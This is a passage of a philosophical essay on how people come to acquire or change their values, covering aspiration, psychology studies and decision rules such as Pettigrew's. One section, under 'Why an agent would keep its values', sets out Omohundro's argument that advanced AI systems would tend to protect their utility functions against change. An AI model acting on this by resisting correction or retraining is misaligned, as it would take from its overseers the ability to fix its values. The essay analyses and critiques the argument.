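so she should take it. Callard could object to the 20, since Gina doesn't yet know what she would be getting. Gina has to rely on her friends' evident pleasure, as she might rely on their opinion of a restaurant. This is reasonable, but it makes the result fragile. If she had put the figure at 15, the music class would have scored 5.2 and she should have chosen psychology.

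So critics seem to be right that people can acquire new values for familiar reasons. Callard's account is more useful as a description of what the process is like, especially how hard it is to judge one's own progress. She thinks that people trying to acquire a value depend on others who hold it more securely, though less so over time. Most people do seem to need such help, but Wolfson mentions a possible exception, the blues musician Paul Pena, who taught himself Tuvan throat singing.

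They may also be unsure whether they are making progress or only pretending. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard’s “Aspiration”*, gives the example of trying to like yoga. In class she might find it hard to tell whether she is relaxed or just telling herself that she is, and her friends might wonder too. Social pressure makes this harder to tell, since someone can want to be seen as healthy and mistake this for wanting to be healthy. A person may have to wait to find out which it was.

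### Working towards a bad value

Callard claims that people can aspire only to something good. Thomason reports her example of someone who wants to be a gangster. Callard thinks he is ambitious rather than aspiring, because he wants power and wealth, and being a gangster has no further value that he could come to appreciate.

Thomason worries that this moralises value too much. In 1975 Lemmy Kilmister, the singer of Motörhead, said his band would be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world. It is hard to say what is good about being the dirtiest, but we can imagine the band turning up their amplifiers and practising until they could play faster. It would be strange to deny that they were aspiring to something just because their goal sounds disreputable.

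Motörhead's aim isn't really bad, though. A gang recruit might have no interest in money but admire the older members for their loyalty to one another and their lack of pity. Violence makes him feel sick, and he is ashamed of this. He studies how the others behave, forces himself to join beatings, and relies on them to tell him how he is doing. After a year, violence no longer makes him feel sick, and he is proud of the change.

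The recruit has done much the same things as Jane. Callard can say that he was never aspiring, because pitilessness has no value. But that answer would not have helped him at the start, when he had people he respected, a vague sense of something worth having, and the feeling that he fell short of it. The example is also another reason to doubt that the later self sets the standard, because the recruit's later self approves of what he did. If that approval doesn't count, it must be because pitilessness is bad.

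*Enough Is Enough*, in The Point, reports a related complaint from the philosopher Kate Manne that aspiration is often an attempt to do better by "bankrupt moral values", such as having a thinner body or a fancier degree. It replies that Callard's likely readers already know this, and that she is entitled to ask a different question. That is a fair defence of her choice of topic, but someone in Jane's position still needs to know whether she is learning to appreciate something or just acquiring the tastes of people with higher status. Katsafanas notes that all of Callard's examples are conventional ones, in which the person has clear models to follow, and Jane and the recruit both have plenty of such models.

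It may help to look at what a person notices as their values change. Katsafanas noticed more about running, and Callard found things in the Greek and Latin texts that she had not expected. Huck's loyalty to Jim came from seeing more of what Jim was like. The recruit, however, made progress mainly by ceasing to notice the pain of the people he hurt. This is not a reliable test, because a torturer can become very observant, and someone who gets over a fear of spiders has also stopped noticing something. But a person has reason to reconsider a value if it becomes easier to hold only as they pay less attention to what it does to others.

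### What people want to change, and what they manage to change

Thomason wonders how common deliberate aspiration is. People can also drift into new values. For example, she might start exercising early because no other time is available, and end up a morning person. She suspects that philosophers, who tend to reflect on their own lives, overestimate how many people set out to change. Psychologists have gathered some evidence about this, although much of it concerns personality traits rather than values. A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, and it can differ from what a person values, as when someone who is untidy by temperament cares a great deal about order.

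In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew these participants well to do the same for them. Both groups wanted less change in traits with more bearing on morality, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This was still true after Sun and Goodwin adjusted for people's existing level of each trait, so the reason was not just that people thought they were already honest enough.

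This suggests that wanting to be morally better is less common than we might expect from philosophers' examples. But the study measured how much people wanted to change their traits, not their values. A person might value honesty above almost everything and not want to change how honest they are. Others might want to care more about music or frivolity, which a list of moral traits would not reveal.

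People may also resist changing traits they see as central to who they are. In four studies for *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. But when an advertisement presented the drug as enabling people to be who they already were, rather than as enhancing them, the preference for less fundamental enhancements disappeared.

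The participants were considering hypothetical drugs, and taking a pill is the method that requires the least effort. People who refuse a pill might accept the same change if it came through practice or from new friends. The effect of the advertisement is also relevant to Giang. He might find the change easier to accept if he thought of Gail's company as bringing out his dry wit than if he thought of it as replacing part of himself, even though he would spend the same evenings with her.

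People who want to be morally better often have reasons that are partly about themselves. In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* (2024), Sun, Goodwin and three colleagues asked 1,818 people, across two studies, to describe one change that would make them more moral. They most often wanted to be more compassionate. The best predictor of their motivation to make the change was how much they thought it would improve their own well-being. These are state-given reasons, and they can get someone started. But they are a poor guide to when the person has succeeded, because someone who still helped others only to feel better would not yet value them in the way compassion involves.

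Wanting to change a trait does not seem to be enough to change it. In *You Have to Follow Through* (2019), Nathan Hudson and colleagues followed 377 students for 15 weeks. Each week the students could accept challenges designed to move them towards the traits they wanted, such as saying hello to someone new in order to become more outgoing. Students who completed more challenges changed more in the direction they wanted. Accepting challenges without completing them did not have this effect. This supports Aristotle and Pascal, who thought people have to act first. But the researchers did not randomly assign the number of challenges each student completed, so students who were already changing may have found the challenges easier to finish. The students also rated their own traits, and someone who has spent 15 weeks trying to be outgoing may be inclined to notice signs of success.

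*Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (2021), a randomised trial by Mirjam Stieger and colleagues, addresses some of these worries. Its 1,523 participants received either a three-month coaching programme on their phones or a place on a waiting list. Those who wanted to increase a trait reported a moderate change of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52), and their friends, relatives and partners noticed a smaller one (d = 0.35). Those who wanted to reduce a trait also reported a change, but the observers saw no statistically significant one. The changes were still present three months after the programme ended. The observers' ratings make it less likely that people were only describing themselves differently. But observers see behaviour, and Giang could become much livelier company while still privately thinking the evenings were wasted.

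In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (2014), Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv measured values directly in three experiments with a total of 142 undergraduates. Some students did exercises about the importance of helping others, partly by persuading themselves of it. The rest did similar exercises about whether personality can change. Before and after, the researchers measured how important the students considered benevolence, or care for other people. The exercises about helping raised its importance among American students and then among Israeli students, who also became more willing to volunteer. In the third experiment, the increase lasted at least four weeks.

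This is better evidence that values can change than any study of traits, but the samples were small, and four weeks is a short time for judging whether someone has come to care about something lastingly. A student's rating of how important benevolence is may also reflect what she judges valuable, though the students' willingness to volunteer suggests that the ratings reflected more than that. Unlike Jane, these students had not set out to acquire the value. The researchers chose it, and the students supplied the arguments. A student who came to care more about other people this way could reasonably ask whether the change was her own work. She might answer by checking whether her arguments for helping people still convinced her now that she knew why she had written them.

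## Letting current values decide

People who know of a method that would change their values have to decide whether to use it. The simplest proposal is that they should decide by the values they have now, as they decide everything else. A thought experiment about Mahatma Gandhi, discussed for years in online writing on rationality, makes this proposal look obviously right. In *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, the pseudonymous blogger erratio (2010) describes a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi without changing his other values. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want his future self to do things that he now finds abhorrent. Being told that he would not regret taking it would hardly reassure him.

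Giang's case is much less dramatic, but if he judges an evening with Gail only by his regard for seriousness, he will avoid her company for the same reason.

### Why an agent would keep its values

The reasoning behind Gandhi's refusal applies to any agent with a utility function, whatever it values. Here, U is the agent's current utility function and V is the one it might switch to.

1. The agent compares outcomes by U.
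2. If the agent switched to V, it would from then on choose whatever scored highest by V.
3. The agent would have the same options, with the same results, whether it had U or V.
4. So switching to V cannot lead to a better result by U than keeping U, and it may lead to a worse one.
5. So the agent should keep U.

Step 4 follows from the first three. An agent with U would pick the option that scores highest by U. An agent with V would pick from the same options, so it could do no better by U. Suppose Gandhi scores a peaceful day at 10 and a day on which he kills someone at 0. After taking the pill, he might score them at 3 and 8, and he would then kill someone. But he decides whether to take the pill using his current scores, and by those, taking it would lead to a 0 instead of a 10.

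The last step needs another assumption, because V might lead the agent to make the same choices as U, so that switching would make no difference. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a paper in AI theory, proves that a self-modifying agent of a certain kind will keep its utility function. The proof deals with ties by assuming that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain, which seems reasonable if changing takes any effort.

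The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee the change. Rafael did not know that a few weeks of watching football in pubs would make him care about it, so he had no chance to protect his earlier values.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI systems in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect their utility functions unless their designers counteracted the tendency. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it.

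Omohundro mentioned three exceptions in the talk. First, an agent might care about its own utility function. His example is an agent that wants the utility function inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible, which it could best achieve by rewriting that function. Second, an agent might delete parts of its utility function that took up a lot of storage if it never expected to use them. Third, an agent might add a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter them from harming it. He credited the third exception to Carl Shulman.

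In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added cases in which an agent would lose even more by refusing to change its values. A very poor system might take a marketer's money to start valuing sales of his products, and a criminal one might agree to value obeying the law to stay out of prison. People sometimes face similar choices.

### Whether it is irrational to drop a goal

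Even if keeping U serves U best, an agent who drops U may not be irrational. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that dropping U would not violate means-rationality, which requires an agent to adopt suitable means to its ends. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, and that night she abandons the goal. On Tuesday she turns down a slice, but by then she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to pursue a goal that she has at the time.

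A short defence of the paper, *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. It claims only that means-rationality does not forbid giving the goal up.

In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic responds with another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal before she has finished. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent her from having one.

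The critic seems to be right about Marian. On the first day, she wants the wall to be blue. If she only wanted to avoid having an unpainted wall and a desire to paint it at the same time, she could just give up the desire, and she could deal with every other unfinished job in the same way.

Another participant in the discussion describes the difference formally. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the world at successive times, V₀ the agent's values now, and V₁, V₂ and so on its values at those later times. An agent could try to maximise

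V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

or

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that used the first sum would protect its values, while one that used the second would immediately switch to very easy goals if it could.

But not everything people want is like a blue wall. Gandhi wants people not to be killed, whatever he may later think about killing. Someone who would like a dessert after dinner usually wants it only if they still feel like it when it comes, so they lose nothing if the wish has passed by then. The preservation argument gives people a reason to protect goals like Gandhi's, but not their appetite for dessert.

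### When other people respond to one's values

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that an agent's values affect the world only through the agent's choices. But people also notice each other's values and treat each other accordingly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate (keep quiet) and 1 if both defect (confess). If only one defects, he gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose also that each player can see exactly what the other values. A selfish player will defect whatever the other does. The other can see this and has no reason to cooperate, so they get 1 each. If they both came to care about cooperating with anyone who had the same concern, they would get 3 each. A selfish player prefers 3 to 1, so by his own selfish values he should stop being selfish.

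However, his new values have to be conditional. If he became willing to cooperate with everyone, a selfish partner would take advantage of him and he would get 0. And he gains only if his partner has changed or also changes.

Duncan Macintosh's *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993) defends changes like this. His everyday examples include a competitor who would win more often if she didn't want so badly to win, and a borrower whose friend would be happier to lend him money if he were less fond of money. He also discusses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone will give you a million dollars tonight if by then you want to drink a poison tomorrow that will make you ill for a while. You don't have to drink the poison to get the money.

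Macintosh proposes that a set of preferences is rational only if having a different set would not do more to bring about what the first set is aimed at. Suppose you want as many of another person's marbles as you can get. The owner will give you five if you come to want exactly five, and none otherwise. Your present desire fails this test because you would get more marbles without it.

Macintosh agrees that current values should decide, but he thinks the best way to serve them is sometimes to replace them. If he is right, the mistake in the preservation argument is to conclude that U should be kept because changes should be judged by U.

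It is less clear that people could make these changes. Macintosh thinks that our preferences would change automatically once we saw the advantage. Hieronymi's argument gives reason to doubt this, since the million dollars bears on whether it would be good to want the poison, not on whether the poison is worth drinking. But Macintosh adds that people could bring about the change indirectly, for example by taking a pill or spending time with the right or wrong people.

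Letting current values decide can also have strange consequences. Suppose the owner will give you five marbles only if you come to hate marbles, and will then force them on you. Macintosh thinks you should still come to hate them. You want marbles now, so you prefer five to none, and you don't yet have the hatred that would make them unwelcome. One might object that you would be arranging your own frustration, but he replies that this matters to your choice only if you care about it now.

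Macintosh defends this reply with the example of someone who wants to spend all his money on films but will wish at fifty that he had bought a house. Macintosh says this person can't choose by both preferences, because he would have to prefer films to a house and a house to films. But the person could give some weight to each preference, as Pettigrew proposes. The marbles case is still less troubling for real people than it looks, because most of them already care about not being miserable later, so their current values would count against the bargain.

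Someone could also object that you can't satisfy a desire by getting rid of it, because by the time the marbles arrive, there is no desire left for them to satisfy. Macintosh answers that people buy life insurance so that their families will have money after they die, when they themselves will no longer want anything. If a desire had to last until its object arrived, buying life insurance for this reason would make no sense. He accepts that an adult who inherits the baseball cards he wanted as a child is no better off for it. But he thinks rational people aim to bring about what they now want, whether or not they will be around to enjoy it. This is plausible for Gandhi's aims, but not for a desire for dessert.

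The riskiest changes are those that make a threat believable. Macintosh imagines that Christ, who wants as little harm as possible, faces an evil empire that will attack his people unless it expects him to retaliate. He could deter it by acquiring the values of Dr Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would kill 100 people and retaliation would kill another 900. If Christ keeps his values, the empire will attack and 100 people will die. If he changes them and the empire still attacks with probability q, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 × q. By his current values, he should change only if q is less than one tenth. If he has misjudged the empire and it attacks anyway, he will retaliate, because he will no longer have the values that would have stopped him.

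An agreement is often a safer way to get the same benefits. Two selfish prisoners who could make an enforceable agreement to keep quiet would get 3 each and could stay selfish. A comment on erratio's post describes two people who might want to exchange values. Alex has a talent for painting but cares about how much good music people compose, while Beth has a talent for composing but cares about how many good paintings there are. If they exchanged values, each would want to do what they were good at, and Alex's original wish for more music would come true. But Alex could instead promise to paint as long as Beth composed. They would have a reason to exchange values only if they couldn't rely on each other to keep a promise.

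### Values about values, and concerns that are burdens

The preservation argument also fails if U ranks which values the agent has. In the earlier example, Giang's regard for seriousness and frivolity led him to score keeping away from Gail at 10 and seeing more of her at 7. Suppose he also gives 4 to being someone with her balance. Seeing more of her now scores 7 + 4 = 11, so his current values favour the change. Omohundro's agent with a goal about its own utility function was an artificial example of this. A more ordinary example is a couple who hope that having children will make them less selfish. Adding the 4 to the 7 treats Giang's wish to have Gail's balance as one concern among many, whereas rules that follow higher-order preferences would give it special authority.

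People are also glad to lose some of their concerns. *Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, a post on an online forum, gives the example of someone with a pollen allergy who has to care about pollen and may even come to see it as an enemy. She would gladly take a drug that let her stop caring about pollen, but not one that shut down her whole immune system, because some of the things it reacts to are dangerous. The post suggests using this as a test: if someone would refuse to give up a concern, they regard it as morally significant.

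One reply to the post is that the allergy drug does not change the woman's utility function. She wanted to think without sneezing, and she still does. Her concern about pollen was a derived preference, like the preference for the winning lottery ticket, and it goes away when she no longer needs it. The reply seems right, because the preservation argument is about what agents value for its own sake, so the allergy sufferer is not an exception to it.

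The doctor who loses weeks of sleep over each death is a harder case, because she values her patients' lives for their own sake. But she also values her health and her marriage, and she may think that an exhausted doctor is not much use to her patients. If so, her current values as a whole favour a treatment that would make her care slightly less. They would probably not favour one that left her indifferent to whether her patients lived.

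The person who made the point about the allergy drug adds that the post's test fails when refusing to change would have very bad consequences. Suppose someone will certainly kill twenty people unless Gandhi takes the pill. If Gandhi cares only about how many people die, he should take it if he expects to kill fewer than twenty, even though killing still matters enormously to him. If he cares above all about never killing anyone himself, he should refuse, however many people the other person would kill.

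### A series of small pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a weaker pill that Gandhi might find more tempting. It would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder, and someone offers him a million dollars to take it. He accepts, because he would still be extremely peaceful and could perhaps save some lives by giving the money to charity. He is then offered another million dollars to take the same pill again.

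Suppose Gandhi's reluctance starts at 100 and each pill lowers it by one point. At any level, he is comfortable with falling another five points but no further. At 100, he plans to take five pills and stop at 95. But once he reaches 95, he is comfortable with falling to 90, and at 90 he is comfortable with 85. He never minds taking the next pill, and he ends up rampaging through Delhi, which the original Gandhi would have done almost anything to prevent.

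This happens only if Gandhi fails to consider what he will do after each pill. If he could predict this perfectly, he would stop early. At 5 or below, he would take all the remaining pills, because he would be comfortable ending at 0. At 6, he would refuse the next pill, because it would lead him all the way to 0, and six points down is too far. From anywhere between 7 and 11, he could therefore go down to 6, knowing he would stop there. At 12, he would refuse for the same reason as at 6. He would refuse at every multiple of six, and the first one he reaches is 96, so he would take four pills and refuse the fifth.

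But this reasoning is fragile. At 96, Gandhi refuses the next pill only because he is sure that taking it would lead him to fall to 90. If he thought he would probably stop at 95, he would take it.

Alexander's remedy is to set a fixed limit in advance. He calls it a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an option because it stands out. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or give his most prized possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Even a Gandhi with perfect foresight would gain from this, because he could safely take a fifth pill and collect another million dollars.

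The limit has to matter to Gandhi when he wants to break it. The pills affect only his reluctance to murder, so at 95 he should care about keeping his word as much as he did at 100. If they also made him less honest, each pill would weaken the oath. Giving his possessions to a friend would avoid this problem, but only if he valued them more than another million dollars for charity, and the historical Gandhi owned very little.

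Alexander also describes playing a computer game on a work night. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, and at ten past he wants ten more. He does better to treat the choice as stopping at midnight or playing all night. Midnight is a good limit because it stands out. If he chose 12:10 instead, he could just as easily choose 12:20 when the time came.

Giang could use a limit too, by promising a friend that he would see Gail once a week at most. But he wants to spend time with her partly because she understands something about frivolity that he doesn't. After a year, he might have good reason to think the limit too strict, and he would be holding himself to a decision he made when he knew less. Gandhi's limit doesn't have this problem, because the pills don't teach him anything.

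### Binding a later self

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who tries to hold his later self to his present values, a well-known case that Beck (1989) quotes and criticises in *Parfit and the Russians*. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses.

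Parfit approves of her refusal. In his view, a person's identity over time depends on psychological connections, such as memories, which can weaken until it makes sense to talk of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the earlier self, so the later self, like any other person, cannot release her from it.

Beck objects that, on Parfit's own view, nobody can bind another person by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, then the young man was trying to give away someone else's inheritance. If he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so her promise may no longer bind her. And if her husband's loss of his ideals is like a death, she is now his widow, but the document requires the consent of his wife.

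Parfit's defenders could reply that these connections are a matter of degree. The husband has lost his socialism but has kept many of his memories and character traits. His wife might then owe something both to the young man who asked for the promise and to the older one who wants her to break it. Beck says nobody knows whether these obligations cancel out.

Macintosh would deny that the young man's ideals are essential to him. He thinks that people can remain the same through great changes in their values, as long as the later values develop rationally from the earlier ones. On his view, even Christ could come to share Dr Strangelove's values in this way and still be Christ. Ideals that fade because someone has grown comfortable have not developed rationally, but Macintosh accepts that a person can acquire an irrational preference without becoming someone else.

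We may not need to decide whether the nobleman is still the same self. People often make decisions that their later selves have to live with, such as having children or selling a house. If the nobleman had owned the land at 25 and given it away then, few people would think he had wronged his 45-year-old self. The document is more troubling because he expects to disagree later and arranges for his later opinion not to count.

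Suppose another young landowner despises the peasants, and has noticed that the men in his family become more generous as they age. He signs a document that prevents him from giving his land away without his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent. At 45 he is ashamed of this and begs her to release him. Most of us would think she should. But he had as much right to bind his later self as the socialist did. If we side with the socialist's younger self and this landowner's older self, we must have some other reason, most obviously that their values were better at those ages.

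How someone expects to change also matters. The nobleman expects his ideals to fade with time, and has no reason to think he will learn anything that counts against them. If he expected to change his mind after spending years among the peasants and finding out what they wanted, he would have less reason to overrule his later self. Giang also has less reason to overrule his later self, because his change would come from learning what Gail sees in frivolity.

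### Whether the argument protects bad values

erratio's post compares Gandhi with Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless and will never get better. Someone offers Charlie a pill that would permanently cure his depression without side effects. He refuses because he does not want his future self to be deluded into thinking that everything is fine. He seems to reason as Gandhi does, yet most people would say that Gandhi should refuse his pill and Charlie should take his.

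Charlie may be mistaken about the facts. He doesn't want to be deluded, but he is wrong about how his life could go, since the pill would make it much better. If someone convinced him of this, he might accept the cure without changing his values. A comment on the post suggests that he may also care about other things that would give him a reason to accept, such as his family, whom his depression is harming.

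Neither response would work for the gang recruit who trained himself not to feel pity. He knows that his victims suffer, and he may care about nothing that would give him a reason to feel pity again. If someone offered him a pill to restore his pity, he could go through the five steps of the preservation argument and correctly conclude that, by his current values, he should refuse it. None of the steps depends on what U contains, so the argument supports keeping his values as strongly as it supports keeping Gandhi's.

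A defender can reply that the argument is only about which choice would best serve an agent's values, not about whether those values are good. We can accept that the recruit is reasoning well and still think his values are terrible, and the people he hurts have good reason to try to change them. This reply is fair, but it means the argument cannot help someone who suspects their own values are mistaken.

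Suppose a woman believes that the butler is innocent. Her belief implies that coming to think him guilty would be a mistake, but it would be absurd for her to stay away from his trial for that reason. She wants to be right about him, and the trial might show her that she is wrong. If values can also be mistaken, people could see a change in their values as a possible correction, and have a reason not to protect the ones they have. But philosophers disagree about whether values can be mistaken, and if they can't, there is nothing to correct and the comparison fails.

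Giang already thinks his balance of seriousness and frivolity is worse than Gail's. But judging something valuable is not the same as valuing it, so his utility function may not reflect this opinion. He could then follow the preservation argument without any error in reasoning, avoid Gail, and protect values he thinks are worse than hers.

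## Letting preferred values decide

If Giang let the values he wants to have decide, he would not have to protect values he thinks are worse than Gail's. When his wish for her balance was just one concern among others, he would still have avoided her if the wish had been weaker. A rule that lets preferred values decide instead uses the wish to determine how much Gail's whole way of scoring the options should count.

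Pettigrew calls a rule of this kind the Utility of Utility Solution. A person following it takes each utility function they might have, scores every act by it, multiplies each score by how much they want to have that function, and adds up the results. Suppose there are two utility functions, U₁ and U₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ for how much the person wants to have each. If the person knows how each act would turn out, the total for an act a is

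w₁ × U₁(a) + w₂ × U₂(a)

and they should choose the act with the highest total.

Pettigrew finds something close to this in Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions*. Strohmaier and Messerli explain her proposal with the example of Anne, who has always dreamed of starting a family with her partner but now wants to keep travelling. She expects she would prefer having settled down if they had a baby. On Ullmann-Margalit's proposal, Anne should ask whether she wants to become someone who prefers having a child or to remain someone who prefers travelling. Ullmann-Margalit thought nobody could make such a choice rationally, so she may have seen asking this question as part of making it reasonably.

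She also advised people to take small steps where they can. A woman who is unsure about marrying a man could live with him for a while, to get some sense of that life and of who she would be in it. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that Anne can't try out having a child this way, and that looking after nephews and nieces may not be the same. Giang can try out his choice, since he can see Gail a few times and then stop.

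### The adoption case

In Pettigrew's own example, a man is deciding whether to adopt a child. He would rather stay childless, but he would like to be someone who would rather be a parent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he scores the options like this:

| | Weight | Adopting | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current values | 0.3 | 4 | 6 |
| Preferred values | 0.7 | 8 | 5 |

Adopting gets 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8, and staying childless gets 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.3, so he should adopt.

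The result depends on the weights. Let w be the weight of his preferred values, so that his current values have a weight of 1 − w. Adopting then scores 4 + 4w and staying childless scores 6 − w, so adopting wins if w is above 0.4. For Giang, with the scores used earlier, the threshold is 0.5. He should therefore see more of Gail if he wants her values more than his own, and Pettigrew agrees that the rule handles Giang's case correctly.

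Oddly, a threshold of 0.4 means the rule can recommend adopting a child even when the man prefers to stay childless and prefers to go on preferring it. Suppose he would slightly rather keep his current values, so that the parental values get a weight of 0.45. The rule still recommends adopting, because the parental values favour it by 3 points, while his current values favour staying childless by only 2.

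That comparison makes sense only if a point is worth the same on both sets of values. Dividing the parental scores by ten gives 0.8 for adopting and 0.5 for staying childless, which represent the same parental values as before. But with the original weights of 0.3 and 0.7, adopting would score 1.76 and staying childless 2.15, so the man should stay childless.

It is hard to justify one choice of scale over another. We can measure how much someone values an outcome by the risks they would take to get it. If the man thought staying childless was as good as a 60 per cent chance of his best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of his worst, staying childless would be 60 per cent of the way up his scale. But this method only places an outcome between his own best and worst. We can't use it to find out whether the best outcome matters as much to him now as it would if he had parental values.

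We could score everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best 1. Pettigrew objects to this with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse and worse ways life could go. Each new nightmare then scores 0, which raises the scores of everything above it, including lemon ice cream. But Michael can't make ice cream more valuable to himself by imagining something horrible.

Another approach is to look for something that matters equally on both sets of values. If the man would care just as much about getting chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla whether or not he wanted to be a parent, we could use that difference as a common unit. This rule needs only a common unit, because adding the same number to both parental scores would raise the totals for adopting and staying childless equally. But it is hard to see how he could know that the ice cream would matter just as much. He might take exactly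 the same risks whether a child would matter more to him and ice cream the same, or a child would matter the same and ice cream less. Pettigrew thinks that people have some insight into how much things mattered to their past selves. That would help the man after he had become a parent, but he has to decide before then.

The weights cause a similar problem. If the man's desires to have the two sets of values are 3 and 7, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. But these desires have no natural zero either, so 13 and 17 would represent them just as well, and would give weights of about 0.43 and 0.57. This makes no difference in the table, since 0.7 and 0.57 are both above the threshold of 0.4. If the threshold had been 0.6, adopting would have come out better with the first pair of weights but not with the second.

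### Acting on preferred values and acquiring them

Pettigrew describes two versions of the rule. On the first, people should choose whatever will bring their values into line with the values they want to have. On the second, which he thinks may be better, they should choose the act with the highest weighted sum, as in the table. Both versions support adopting a child, because the parental values favour it and the man would acquire those values by doing it.

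They disagree in other cases. Tess would like to care about people with malaria as much as a colleague does. She could give her spare £2,000 to a charity that provides mosquito nets, or spend it on visiting a clinic abroad, which she is sure would make her care that much. She is elderly and will have no more money to give, so caring more would not help anyone with malaria. By her preferred values, giving scores 9 and the visit scores 1. By her current values, giving scores 2 and the visit scores 3, since she likes to travel. With weights of 0.7 for preferred values and 0.3 for current ones, giving gets 6.9 and the visit gets 1.6. Giving has the higher weighted sum, although only the visit would give her the values she wants.

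If Tess were 30 and well paid, the versions might agree again. The visit could lead to decades of larger gifts, so her preferred values might favour it too.

Which version Tess should follow seems to depend on why she wants to care. If she has concluded that people with malaria matter more than she had thought, she should give the money. Her reason is about them, and they need the nets whether or not she feels anything. But if she wants to care because she would be a warmer person and have more to talk about with her colleague, giving the money would do neither, and she has more reason to visit the clinic.

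The weighted sum can go badly wrong when the person's only reasons are of this second, state-given kind. Someone facing the demon who punishes people for not admiring him strongly wants to admire him. His admirers would score building him a shrine very highly, so if her wish is strong enough, the weighted sum favours building one. But building a shrine won't make her admire him, so she will still be punished. She would do better to look for a hypnotist, who might be able to make her admire him.

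A defender could restrict the weighted sum to people who want other values because they think those values are better. This would exclude the person facing the demon and include Tess, if her wish to care is for the sake of people with malaria. But her preferred values would then count because she judges them better, and her wish to have them would matter only as a sign of that judgement.

### When the wish changes too

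Pettigrew's first objection is that people's higher-order preferences often change along with the values they are about. A man might prefer to stay childless and be glad to have that preference. If he adopted a child, he would prefer being a parent and be glad to have that preference instead. So if he asked himself which values he wants to have, he would give one answer now and the opposite answer as a parent.

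If this man uses his current higher-order preferences, the rule does give him an answer, which is to stay childless. But his current values already favour that, so the rule offers him no independent guidance. Someone who doubted that current values should decide would have the same doubt about current higher-order preferences. The man could turn to his third-order preferences, about which second-order preferences to have, but those might change as well. Pettigrew thinks this could go on for ever.

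In the opposite case, someone always wants the values he doesn't have. While he is childless, he wishes he wanted to be a parent, and once he is a parent, he wishes he preferred the childless life. If he followed the rule, he might adopt a child and then find that following it meant spending his evenings as if he had no child. Strohmaier and Messerli agree with Pettigrew that the rule only moves the problem of changing values up a level.

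This objection does not affect people whose higher-order preferences would stay the same. Suppose that after a year of seeing Gail every week, Giang would still think she had the balance right. He wants her values now and would go on wanting them, so he does not have to choose between two opinions about which values to have. Pettigrew accepts that the rule succeeds in some cases, and this objection is meant to show only that the rule is incomplete.

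### Handel and spy fiction

Pettigrew's second objection is that the rule may go wrong even in the cases it covers, because there is no principled reason to prioritize higher-order preferences. He compares a conflict between levels of preference with a conflict between beliefs. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C has to give up the belief, give up the denial, or revise both. In the same way, someone who wants different preferences could change their preferences, stop wanting different ones, or do some of each. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, he relates this to a debate about Frankfurt's account of autonomy and cites Marilyn Friedman's 1986 work.

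Pettigrew's reader of spy fiction shows why the second kind of repair can be the right one. He wishes he loved Handel, but he despises this wish as snobbery and would rather be at peace with his tastes. Suppose a choir is singing a Handel oratorio in town tonight. His second-order preference favours going, in the hope of learning to love it. His third-order preference favours staying at home with a spy novel and not feeling bad about it. If his self-criticism is fair, he should drop the wish and keep the spy novels.

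If a higher level always had more authority, his wish for peace would override his wish to love Handel because it is one level up. But if he then idly wished to be troubled by his tastes, thinking it might make him more interesting, this fourth-order preference would override his wish for peace. How he should spend his evenings would depend on how many levels he had happened to consider.

However, the comparison with conflicting beliefs doesn't fit everyone. The smoker who would prefer to prefer abstaining and the physician who wants to crave a drug are both consistent and have nothing to repair. But these cases give the rule little support, because the smoker's current utility function already covers both what he does and what he would like to prefer. He can use it to decide without giving his higher-order preference extra authority.

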